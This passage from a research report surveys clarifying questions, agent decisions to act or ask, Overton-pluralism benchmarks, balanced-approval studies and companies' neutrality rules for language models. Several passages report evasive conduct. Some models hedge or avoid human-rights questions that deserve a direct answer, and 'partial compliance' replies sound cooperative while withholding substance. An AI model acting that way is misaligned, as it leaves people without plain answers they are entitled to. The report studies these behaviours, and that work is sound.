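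Human annotators may create the same pressure. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that people who compare single replies prefer a complete answer based on a guess over a clarifying question whose benefit they can't yet see. This would help explain why models still rarely ask for clarification in practice, as *Let Me Clarify* (2026) notes.

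Their remedy is to label a question according to the answers it leads to. For factual queries with several accepted answers, they simulated one user for each answer, let each user reply to the model's question, and checked whether the model then gave that user the expected answer. They preferred the response that satisfied the most users and chose the direct answer in a tie. The method needs every annotator's answer, because a majority label keeps only one of the readings that a good question has to distinguish.

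The researchers scored models with F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of expected answers it finds. Among models that always asked a question first, training on these labels raised F1 by 4.4 to 5.6 points out of 100 compared with an ordinary reward model. Learning when to ask was harder. A version of Llama-2 that could choose between asking and answering agreed with human labels of which queries were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, while choosing at random with the same number of questions would have agreed 52.1% of the time.

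### Agents that should ask before acting

Failing to ask a question can do more harm when the assistant is an agent that edits files or sends emails. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests this decision with 156 short scenarios, each containing an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can go ahead, seek the user's approval, request a missing fact, or refuse. Ninety-six of the scenarios form 48 pairs that each vary one of four features: whether the user requested the action, how serious a mistake would be, whether the action is reversible, and whether other people will see the result. In one pair, the user wants generated files cleaned out of a Downloads folder. The agent is about to move a thumbnail image to the Trash in one version and to delete it permanently in the other.

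Three computer-science students labeled every scenario. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.543 on whether the agent should act at all and 0.437 on which of the four responses was right. They were unanimous on 79 scenarios, split two to one on 70, and had no majority on seven. So people also disagree about when an agent should ask, and nearly half of the "right" answers were chosen by only two of the three students.

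Ten models matched the majority label 50.6% to 73.4% of the time. A crude keyword rule, which Pochampally wrote after seeing the scenarios, reached 69.1% and beat eight of them. But the rule's decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, so a high score doesn't show that a model responds to the features that matter. Switching between equivalent versions of the same question also changed how often one model chose to act by 52.5 percentage points.

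The models were also more categorical than the annotators. When the instruction no longer covered the proposed action, every model's rate of acting fell by at least 78 points. The annotators' votes for acting fell only from 80.6% to 52.8%. That caution isn't necessarily a fault. If a share $q$ of users would object to an action, the harm to each of them is $H$, and a question costs every user $c$, the agent should ask when

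$$qH > c$$

If an unwanted permanent deletion does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary question, the agent should ask before deleting when more than one user in a hundred would object. If an unwanted move to the Trash does only twice as much harm as the question, the agent should act without asking unless more than half of users would object. A single agent can act on a distributional label in this way, although three annotators are far too few to estimate a share of one in a hundred.

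Models may choose differently when they act than when they judge a proposed action. Pochampally gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks with simulated tools, and all ten asked less often than they had when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which agreed with the annotators most, asked in 47.5% of cases when judging and 4.2% when acting. The tasks also did not show the models the proposed action or mention permission, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

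Explicit rules worked much better. When a written policy settled whether to act or ask, the three models tested got 97.3% to 100% right, averaged over the two kinds of case. These were mostly synthetic cases with clear answers, but they suggest that developers should turn annotators' splits into written instructions about when to ask, rather than rely on the model to infer it. The wording of the question also affected whether agents acted on the answer. After a simulated user answered "yes", agents went ahead in 97.5% of the cases where they had asked only for permission, but in 75% of those where they had also asked for information in the same question.

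### How users respond

Users seem to like clarifying questions, but answering them may make users check recommendations less carefully. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. Half of them answered two questions about their preferences before each recommendation. They felt better understood and were more satisfied than the other group, but they spent 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 81. Some recommendations broke a stated requirement, such as a one-week deadline. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of these unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. The false reassurance was greatest when the fault involved a topic the questions had covered. People accepted 60% of those recommendations, compared with 43% when the fault lay elsewhere.

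Refusals to answer are much less popular. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 599 people were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. Unexplained refusals scored about 1.2 out of 5. Giving a brief reason raised the score to 1.91 when the assistant refused two questions out of 18, but made no significant difference when it refused four.

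The researchers left out polarizing topics, so their results don't show how people react when an assistant won't take a side on a car ban. In a smaller experiment reported in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song et al., 2026), trust averaged 5.49 for a balanced chatbot and 4.56 for one that opposed the user's view. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty improved trust, satisfaction and accuracy.

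But users can also be content with a vague answer. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied how 480 people reacted to several ways of handling requests that might be harmful. One was "partial compliance", a reply that sounds cooperative but is deliberately general and omits anything the user could act on. It reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal, although people liked full answers best. For the locked door, a general answer may be a reasonable compromise. On the car ban, it would be the bad hedge, and a developer who looked only at satisfaction ratings might not notice.

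## Presenting several views in one reply

When a question has several defensible answers, a reply can set out all of them, as the balanced reply about the car ban does. This is Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window, a term from political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer "correct" if somebody can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is merely "reasonable" if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The window $W(x)$ is the set of all reasonable answers to a question $x$. If $M(x)$ is the set of views that a reply presents, the reply is Overton-pluralistic when

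$$M(x) = W(x)$$

Most replies fall short of this, so Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measure how much of the window a reply represents:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|M(x) \cap W(x)|}{|W(x)|}$$

Suppose the window for the car ban contains four views: ban all cars, ban them with exemptions, charge drivers to enter, or leave the center open. A reply that presents three of them has a coverage of 0.75.

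Overton pluralism answers the output claim more directly than a voting rule or a lottery, because one paragraph can include all four positions and everyone who asks can get the same paragraph. The developer needs only one model and no information about the user.

Presenting several views in one reply works only when a description of the disagreement is an acceptable response. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested models on clinical cases and found that their explanations usually discussed values on both sides, averaging 0.86 out of 1 on a measure adapted from coverage. But the models' recommendations stayed highly consistent, so a patient whose priorities favored a different recommendation would have seen those priorities mentioned and then outweighed.

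The window also doesn't show how common each view is. A 60/40 split and a 90/10 split produce the same window if 10% support is enough for a view to count as reasonable. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) found across large sets of book reviews that some models covered nearly the full range of points human reviewers made but still underrepresented the rarer ones.

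Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly defined window can lead to false balance, where a fringe view gets the same standing as a common one. They suggest stating how much support each view has, although models in 2024 were bad at this. A developer can't get that figure from a distributional label alone, because people can prefer a balanced reply to a one-sided reply they agree with. To tell users how many residents support the ban, the developer has to ask residents about it directly.

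### Which views belong in the window

A preference label can't supply the list of views either. As Wu and Bodhwani point out, people can't select a viewpoint that is missing from the candidate replies. If no candidate suggested charging drivers to enter, the votes wouldn't reveal that many people want it. The split shows that a question is contested, but the developer has to find the views somewhere else.

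Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping similar answers, and then polling people again on which answers are reasonable. Answers below a minimum level of support drop out. Alternatively, a developer could list unreasonable answers and check whether a reply implies any of them. Under both methods, somebody has to set the limit. A 5% minimum removes a view held by 4% of people from every reply, while lowering the minimum to 1% makes replies longer and lets in more fringe views.

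Disputes about facts need separate treatment, as they do with hedging, because a widely held belief about traffic would meet the definition even if traffic counts had shown it to be false. Sorensen and colleagues allow extra top-down restrictions, for safety for example, and a developer could add one to exclude claims that the evidence contradicts.

The window also depends on whose opinions the developer surveys, since a view on gun ownership that is ordinary in Texas may be rare in Japan. Wu and Bodhwani searched the literature up to October 2026 and found four works that met their criteria for measuring Overton pluralism against human views. All four used a general population, and none compared the windows of different countries or social groups. Wu and Bodhwani propose asking several groups the same question and recording which views each group considers defensible, including any disagreement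 within the group.

Even with a good window, coverage alone is easy to inflate, because a model can raise it by listing more views. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair it with validity, the share of the presented views that people actually hold or regard as defensible:

$$\text{validity} = \frac{|M(x) \cap W(x)|}{|M(x)|}$$

A reply that presents three of the four views on the car ban, and no others, has a coverage of 0.75 and a validity of 1. A reply that lists all four along with six views that nobody holds has a coverage of 1 and a validity of 0.4. The second reply scores higher on coverage, though it badly distorts the debate. The strict definition, $M(x) = W(x)$, requires both measures to be 1. Both measures also require removing paraphrases first, because otherwise one view worded three ways will count as three.

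### OvertonBench

Poole-Dayan and colleagues built OvertonBench, the largest human test of coverage so far. They recruited 1,208 people representative of the United States by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Its 60 questions came from two existing datasets. Fifteen were about political subjects such as tariffs and the death penalty, and 45 were about broader values, including work, religion and family.

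Each participant answered three of the questions in writing. They then read replies to the same questions from eight language models and rated how far each reply represented their own perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). This produced 28,992 ratings, from about 60 people per question. Participants also voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.

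An algorithm adapted from Polis, a system for mapping opinions in large online discussions, determined the window by grouping people who voted alike. Each group counted as one viewpoint. On average, people agreed with 85% of the statements by others in their own group and 49% of those by people outside it. A reply represented a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4 ("mostly represented"). A model's score is its average coverage over all the questions, and a weighted version counts each viewpoint in proportion to the size of its group.

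The gun-control question shows how the two scores differ. The participants fell into six groups. One group, about 61% of participants, wanted stricter laws. Another, about 5%, accepted some regulation but also affirmed gun rights. A reply that represents only these two groups has a coverage of $2/6 = 0.33$ and a weighted coverage of about $0.61 + 0.05 = 0.66$. OpenAI's o4-mini received these scores. The other seven models scored 0, because no group gave their replies an average of 4.

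The table gives the results, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions.

| Model | All questions | All questions, weighted | 15 political questions | 45 other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.397 | 0.519 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 | 0.268 | 0.442 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
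| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 | 0.261 | 0.427 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.350 | 0.429 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

All the models scored higher than 0.169, the score for representing a single group on every question. But on the weighted score, only DeepSeek V3 beat 0.524, the score for always representing just the largest group. The overall ranking means little, since only Gemma's unweighted score differed significantly from the average. DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions and first on the others.

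Poole-Dayan and colleagues also pooled the models, counting a viewpoint as represented if at least one of the eight replies represented it. This raised coverage to 0.687, or 0.768 with weighting, so current models can already express many of the views that any one of them misses. But eight one-sided replies could also cover many viewpoints between them, and taking the best of eight ratings from a small group will include some that are high by chance. The pooled score is therefore a generous estimate of the coverage one combined reply would achieve.

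The scores of individual models may be too low, because some of the viewpoints are each held by only one person. On a question about gay conversion therapy, the algorithm found thirteen groups, and two of them contained 82% of the participants. The published shares imply that each of the other eleven groups was a single participant. Three models represented only the two large groups and scored 0.15, even though their weighted score was 0.82.

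High coverage doesn't guarantee a balanced reply either. The benchmark measures whether people feel that a reply represents them, and a reply can make them feel that way by taking their side. On a climate question with four groups, o4-mini represented only the 80% majority that favored regulation, while Llama 4 Maverick represented only a small group that wanted to protect the economy. Both scored 0.25, while GPT-4.1 and two other models scored 0. A reply that described all four groups' views fairly but briefly could also score 0 if everybody rated it 3.

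In the benchmark, models that people saw as more neutral tended to represent fewer viewpoints. Model Slant, the source of the political questions, had already asked people to compare replies for political bias. Across the seven models and 15 questions that appear in both studies, the correlation between perceived neutrality and coverage was −0.41. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a generic centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out minority views, and that a reply with several views can seem biased by comparison. The gun-control and climate results suggest another explanation, that o4-mini gained coverage by agreeing with large groups and seemed slanted for the same reason.

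With only seven models, though, a correlation at least this strong would turn up by chance about 36% of the time. It is good evidence that neutrality and coverage differ, but poor evidence that developers must trade one for the other. Feeling represented by a reply also differs from approving of it, and *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) is about approval.

### Scores for newer models

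The eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and repeating the human study for every release would be expensive. Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how each participant would rate a new reply, given the participant's written opinion and ratings of other replies. With these predicted ratings, three newer models scored below o4-mini's 0.362 on the 15 political questions: Grok-4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 scored 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188.

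However, the automated scores are less reliable than they look. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores, but they replaced the human ratings with the judge's for only one model at a time, so the other seven scores were still human. Ranking all eight models by the judge's published scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking, mostly because the judge ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first and people ranked it seventh. Without that model, the correlation is about 0.68. The judge's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.66 points on average, hardly better than the 0.70 from using the average of the participant's other ratings as the prediction.

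*Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026) tested more recent models, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Plus, using a different measure. A professional debater had written the main arguments on each side of 28 contested topics, 243 arguments in all. An AI judge, which agreed closely with human annotators, checked whether each reply asserted an argument, raised it only to dismiss it, or left it out. Coverage rose with the length limit, but even with 1,000 words no model asserted more than 58.4% of the arguments on average.

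This figure can't be compared with the OvertonBench scores, because a debater's list of arguments isn't a list of views that people hold. A score of 100% isn't an obvious goal either, since few users want nine arguments about school uniforms. But the study shows that the output claim still partly holds when space is short, because a model has to choose which arguments to keep in a 50-word reply.

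All eight models gave more coverage to socially libertarian and economically left-wing arguments, even after Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan allowed for a slight imbalance in the list. Those arguments also got more of the words and were more likely to be included in short replies. In one reply about abolishing capital punishment, Grok 4 raised arguments on both sides but mentioned those for abolition only to dismiss them, which a simple count of views would miss. The tests gave the models no information about the user, and coverage can fall when a model has information about the user's beliefs.

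### Training a model to present several views

Ordinary preference training already pushes models toward replies that present several views. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared the base version of Llama 2 with the version trained as a chat assistant, using five replies from each model to each of 434 controversial yes-or-no questions. The assistant's replies were about eleven times as long and much more alike, with an average word overlap of 0.36 compared with 0.17 for the base model.

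Lake and colleagues conclude that training made answers look less varied because it moved the variety from separate replies into single, longer ones. GPT-4 classified most of the base model's replies as a plain "yes" or "no", while most of the assistant's replies presented both sides. Lake and colleagues also found that content appearing only in the base model's replies was mostly unhelpful. The experiments used small models that are now old, and language models did much of the judging. Still, the results suggest that training on single preferred answers can produce a reply with several views, so developers don't always need distributional labels to get one. This depends on whether annotators prefer the balanced reply. All hundred prefer it to the case against the car ban, but only 40 prefer it to the case for the ban.

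Base models could also produce assistant-like replies without further training, given a few examples and some hints about content. Asking a model for diverse views is less dependable. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) found that this often led to a rigid "on one hand, on the other" template. It instead used six smaller "community models", each trained on left-wing, centrist or right-wing news or social media. Each community model comments on the user's question, and a main model merges the comments into one reply.

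Feng and colleagues measured the share of values from a reference list that the replies expressed. Their method beat the strongest alternative by 27.8% and 50.3% on the two main models they tested, and human annotators also judged its replies more pluralistic. A developer can fill a gap by adding another community model, without retraining the main one. But as Wu and Bodhwani note, no way of combining components can recover a view that all of them lack, and a set of left, center and right models may add little on a religious question. The method also runs seven models to write one reply, so it doesn't show that a single model could do the same.

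Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained a single model to do it. Their method, OP-GRPO, begins with examples of replies that list several perspectives and then summarize them. Next, the model writes a group of replies to each prompt, and training shifts it toward those that score above the group's average. The reward for a reply is

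$$R = 1.5\,r_{\text{cov}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{uniq}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

Here $r_{\text{cov}}$ is the share of reference perspectives that the reply matches, $r_{\text{uniq}}$ is the share of its own perspectives that are distinct from one another, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is worth up to 0.2 for following the required layout. Suppose there are five reference perspectives, and a reply lists four, of which three match and two are near-duplicates. Its coverage is 0.6 and its uniqueness 0.75, so it earns about $0.9 + 0.225$, plus the reward for format. (In training, the first two parts rise in steps, so the exact figure would differ.)

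A small language model matches perspectives by comparing their meanings, and it can match each reference only once. Without this limit, the score of a 3-billion-parameter model on questions with five reference perspectives fell from 54.6 to 39.4.

Fu and colleagues compared their trained models with untrained ones prompted to give several perspectives, and with a version of *Modular Pluralism*. One test used new situations from the training dataset, and a separate model estimated, from 0 to 100, how strongly each reply implied the reference perspectives. The other used the OvertonBench questions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

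| System | Same dataset | OvertonBench questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, asked for several perspectives | 27.2 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained with OP-GRPO | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Qwen3-8B, asked for several perspectives | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with OP-GRPO | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, asked for several perspectives | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| *Modular Pluralism* | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several perspectives | 39.2 | 0.441 |

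On the familiar kind of question, a 3-billion-parameter model comfortably beat GPT-5.4 without being prompted for several views. On the OvertonBench questions, training still helped both small models, but GPT-5.4 scored higher. So some of the advantage on the first test probably comes from learning what that dataset's perspectives look like. Fu and colleagues also changed the OvertonBench procedure, so GPT-5.4's score of 0.441 doesn't mean that it has overtaken the models that people rated.

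The experiment counts against the fragmentation objection in one respect, since a single small model learned from targets that listed several perspectives without its training signal collapsing. But the targets didn't record what share of annotators held each perspective. A language model wrote the perspectives and people then reviewed them, so high coverage shows agreement with that list more than with a population's views.

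The reward also doesn't measure validity. When Fu and colleagues removed the uniqueness part, replies kept growing as the model padded them to gain coverage. Restoring it stopped the growth, but it penalizes only repetition. Including a perspective that nobody holds doesn't lower the coverage score, and if that perspective is distinct from the others, it can raise the uniqueness score. A developer could subtract points for every perspective that doesn't match one on the reference list, but this would also penalize real views that the list had missed. The penalty would be safe only with a nearly complete list, and OvertonBench found up to nineteen groups on a single question among about sixty people.

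## Whether opposing sides accept the same balanced reply

A reply can include every reasonable view of the car ban and still leave one side feeling badly treated. A high coverage score doesn't rule this out, since a model can raise its score by agreeing with large groups. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether people on opposite sides of an issue approve of the same reply. They recruited 7,434 people in the United States, and their dataset, PARETO, contains 208,152 ratings.

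### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues define a politically neutral reply as one with "maximum equal approval". Picture a graph with conservatives' approval along the horizontal axis and liberals' approval up the vertical axis. Every possible reply is a point on it. The upper-right edge of this cloud of points is the Pareto frontier, where no other reply would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. A diagonal line from the bottom-left corner marks the replies that both sides like equally. The neutral reply is the point where the edge crosses the diagonal. In symbols, it is

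$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} |s_1(y) - s_2(y)|$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the frontier and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two sides' average approval of reply $y$.

The definition needs both parts. Gibberish would lie on the diagonal, because both sides would dislike it equally, but it would be far from the edge. A campaign speech might lie on the edge but far from the diagonal. If the edge is an unbroken curve that crosses the diagonal, the worst-off rule picks the same reply as this definition, because moving along the edge in either direction lowers one side's approval.

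The formula doesn't include the sizes of the two sides, so a question that splits the public 60/40 has the same target as one that splits it 90/10. A developer needs to know which side each rater is on to find that target, and a pooled distributional label doesn't record this. Stray and colleagues defend equal weights partly because equal weighting protects smaller groups, which often have less power. They accept that some developers might prefer approval in proportion to each side's size.

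### Eight replies to each question

The researchers chose 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion, gun control and taxes on the wealthy. For each issue, they sorted people into two sides by their answers to one opinion survey question. They then adapted ten questions per issue from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to emotionally charged in either direction. One of the charged questions was "Why isn't affirmative action racist?"

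Each of the 200 questions had eight replies of about 150 words, making 1,600 replies in total. Five of the eight were default replies from different companies' models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three, one for each side and one balanced. To write the balanced reply, it condensed the two one-sided replies into paragraphs of equal length and added a short opening and a closing about the trade-offs. Each side came first in half of the balanced replies.

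Participants stated their own position on four issues and rated one reply on each, without knowing which model wrote it. The main measure was agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", converted to a scale from 0 to 1 on which "neither agree nor disagree" is 0.5 and "agree" is 0.75. A score of 0.68 therefore means that the average rating was a little below "agree", not that 68% of participants approved.

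| Reply | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues where it was on the frontier | Issues where it was the most equally approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
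| GPT-5.4, conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |

The last column counts only replies on the frontier, because a small gap between the sides doesn't mean that either side likes a reply as much as it could. Grok's default replies had as small an average gap as the balanced reply, but both sides liked them less. That average also obscures differences between issues, since liberals liked Grok's replies more on abortion and conservatives liked them more on deportation.

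The other four models' default replies leaned liberal on average. GPT-5.4's leaned the most, with a gap of 0.12, but its balanced replies had almost no gap, so it could already write replies that both sides accepted about equally. On school vouchers and constitutional protection for hate speech, however, most of the default replies scored higher with conservatives.

Moving from a reply that took their own side to the balanced one cost each side 0.06. These averages also allow a comparison with other ways of choosing a reply. A coin toss between the two one-sided replies would earn about 0.61 from each side, so on average the balanced reply beats that lottery for both. Giving everyone the majority's reply raises average approval only if the majority is large. If a share $w$ of people take the liberal side, the liberal reply does better than the balanced one when

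$$0.75w + 0.47(1-w) > 0.69w + 0.68(1-w)$$

which requires $w$ to be above 78%. The threshold for a conservative majority is the same. On a question that splits the public 60/40, the balanced reply would average 0.69 and the majority's reply 0.64. A single model could use this as a rule for when to give both sides, provided that the developer knows the public's positions on the issue.

The result looks somewhat stronger than it is, for two reasons. The balanced reply contained the same two positions the researchers used to sort participants, whereas a deployed assistant must identify the sides itself. The figures for single issues are also noisy. Each type of reply received about 186 ratings per issue, about 93 from each side. If individual scores typically differ from the average by 0.3, the measured gap between the sides has a standard error of about 0.04. Some of the 20 winners may therefore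 have won by chance, although the averages over all issues are much more precise.

### Readers who object to the other side's paragraph

Every issue had at least one reply that scored above 0.60 with both sides, but the balanced reply worked less well on some issues than on others. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced reply than for the one that took their side. On moving money from the police to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to readers who disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that there "are not two sides of this coin".

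That explanation is plausible, but arguments of equal length aren't necessarily equally good. A conservative might dislike the balanced reply on abortion because its case against abortion was weak or because they objected to its case for legal abortion, and the approval scores can't show which.

A loss of this size also changes the comparison with majority rule. Suppose conservatives' approval on an issue falls from 0.74 for the conservative reply to 0.55 for the balanced one, while liberals' scores match the averages in the table. The conservative reply would then win on average approval with a conservative majority of about 53%. The balanced reply would still be much fairer to liberals, who gave the conservative reply only 0.48.

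Some participants complained of false balance because they thought the evidence or the moral case clearly favored one side. Stray and colleagues used a language model to classify the comments that came with very low ratings. Complaints of false balance appeared in 10% of these comments for balanced replies and 6% for default replies. But people gave balanced replies very low ratings only 4% of the time, compared with 7% for default replies. For each kind of reply, then, about four readers in every thousand gave a very low rating and complained of false balance.

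More surprisingly, 45% of the negative comments about the balanced replies included the complaint that they were one-sided. This resembles what psychologists call the hostile media effect, in which people with strong opinions tend to see even-handed news coverage as biased against them. A developer can't remove every complaint of bias by balancing the reply better, because some come from the reader's own opinions.

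### What approval cannot show

Approval is good evidence of trust. Participants also rated whether a reply was fair and included their view, and whether they trusted the AI and would use it again. All of these ratings were correlated with approval and with each other. A company that wants people on both sides to keep using one assistant therefore has reason to care about equal approval.

Readers are poor judges of bias in their own favor. They rated replies that took their side about as fair as balanced ones, with an average difference of at most 2%. Comparing the two sides' ratings reveals this bias only when the sides disagree. If both believe the same false claim about traffic, a reply that repeats it could get high ratings from both.

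Stray and colleagues hypothesize that equal approval will push models toward accuracy, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side. They didn't test this hypothesis, which depends on readers noticing the errors. They also deliberately chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, and left out factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. The results are therefore of little help in deciding how to answer a question on which one side has its facts wrong.

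The participants also rated replies to other people's questions. Someone who has just asked an angry question about deportation might be less patient with a balanced answer, and approval was lower for charged questions than for neutral ones. All the participants were American, so approval could be quite different in another country. Most were women, and the researchers set quotas of 45% conservatives, 40% liberals and 15% moderates.

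Each issue also had only two sides, so the study couldn't show what happens with the four positions on cars in the city center. Maximum equal approval extends to more sides, but someone has to decide which ones count. Stray and colleagues suggest a rule based on people instead of arguments. If a reply has room for $k$ positions and the population has $n$ people, the reply should represent every group of at least $n/k$ people with similar views. With room for four positions and a hundred residents, any like-minded group of at least 25 would qualify. This rule would give a clear purpose to data on how people's positions are distributed.

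### Neutrality as a matter of degree

Equal approval is only one standard of neutrality, and Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no standard can be completely neutral. Hearing both sides favors values such as tolerance and civility. Moderate views are political views too. Saying nothing tends to help whoever is already stronger. For example, an assistant's refusal to discuss the car ban slightly favors leaving the streets as they are.

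Neutrality is also hard to verify. Judging it by consequences means predicting uncertain effects, and judging it by intentions means knowing what developers were thinking. Bias from training data and annotators is a technical obstacle too. A model that samples its replies could be neutral on average and still give a particular user a slanted one.

This argument shows that a default reply can't be free of values, but not that all defaults are equally slanted. Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that neutrality can come in degrees, and they describe eight ways to approximate it. The drawbacks below are theirs, but the car-ban examples are illustrations added for this report.

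| Approximation | On the car ban | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Decline to answer | Frustrates users and can withhold information they need |
| Avoidance | State how many cars enter the center today | Can seem to endorse current policy |
| Reasonable pluralism | Set out all the reasonable positions | Somebody must define "reasonable", and weak views may gain equal standing |
| Output transparency | Argue for a ban and label the reply as one-sided | The argument can still sway people who read the label |
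| Uniform neutrality | Give every user the same kind of answer | Ignores differences in what users need |
| Reflective neutrality | Mirror the user's own view | Can reinforce existing bias |
| System transparency | Publish the model's known leanings | Leaves the leanings in place |
| Neutrality through diversity | Let users choose among assistants with different leanings | Users face contradictory answers, and most current models lean the same way |

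PARETO's balanced replies are a form of reasonable pluralism, an approach that Fisher and colleagues found models already used often. GPT-4o presented several views in 99.3% of its replies to political opinion questions. The liberal lean of GPT-5.4's default replies suggests that presenting several views isn't enough for equal approval, though the two studies used different models and questions.

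They also found something close to false balance. They turned 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions that they thought deserved a direct answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several perspectives 68.8% of the time and avoided the question 16.7% of the time, while GPT-4o answered directly 64.6% of the time. These models are old, and the AI classifier's labels matched those of human checkers only 75% of the time. Still, a model that has learned to balance contested questions may also balance questions where its developers want a plain answer.

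### Companies' rules for default replies

OpenAI tries to draw that line in its Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, it instructs its models to describe the relevant laws, norms and perspectives on moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, without taking a stance. When asked whether slavery should be legal, they should state clearly that it is wrong. OpenAI also forbids them to avoid a topic only because it is controversial, arguing that refusing to discuss it implicitly supports the status quo. Fisher and colleagues make the same argument about silence. The main changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for the August 2026 version don't include any to these rules.

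When a topic has several significant views, OpenAI says its models should give the strongest arguments for each, with attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. This differs from PARETO's equal paragraphs, and it is one of the few published rules that could use the public's split directly. If 90% of residents wanted to keep cars and 10% wanted a ban, the first view would get most of the space. But a widely accepted view may have weak evidence, and OpenAI doesn't give a formula for weighing the two. Proportional space could also lower the smaller side's approval of the reply, although PARETO didn't test such replies.

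OpenAI's example of a good reply about taxing the wealthy looks much like a balanced reply in PARETO, with a paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs. But GPT-5.4's default replies scored higher with liberals on average. Stray and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning and limited reply length, so ChatGPT may behave somewhat differently. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully match the Model Spec.

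OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of how objective ChatGPT is by default. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, with five versions of each topic ranging from conservative to liberal in slant, according to Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*. Models lose points for expressing political opinions as their own, amplifying a user's emotional language or covering only one side. The Briefly article objects that OpenAI measures these behaviors without ever really defining bias. The behaviors are specific enough to check, but a model could avoid all of them and still choose weaker arguments for one side.

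Anthropic trains Claude to treat political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and analytical rigor, a principle also set out in Claude's constitution. The constitution is Anthropic's final authority on how it wants Claude to behave, but the company warns that training doesn't always achieve this. Anthropic also rewarded Claude in training for answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal, according to *Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness*. That aim differs from equal depth, because an assistant could hide its leanings either by saying very little or while explaining both sides in detail.

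Anthropic measures even-handedness by giving a model pairs of prompts that approach the same contested topic from opposite sides and comparing the replies, according to Plushcap's summary. Anthropic also records refusals and whether a reply acknowledges opposing perspectives. In the November 2025 results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic reported that Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro performed about as well as its own model.

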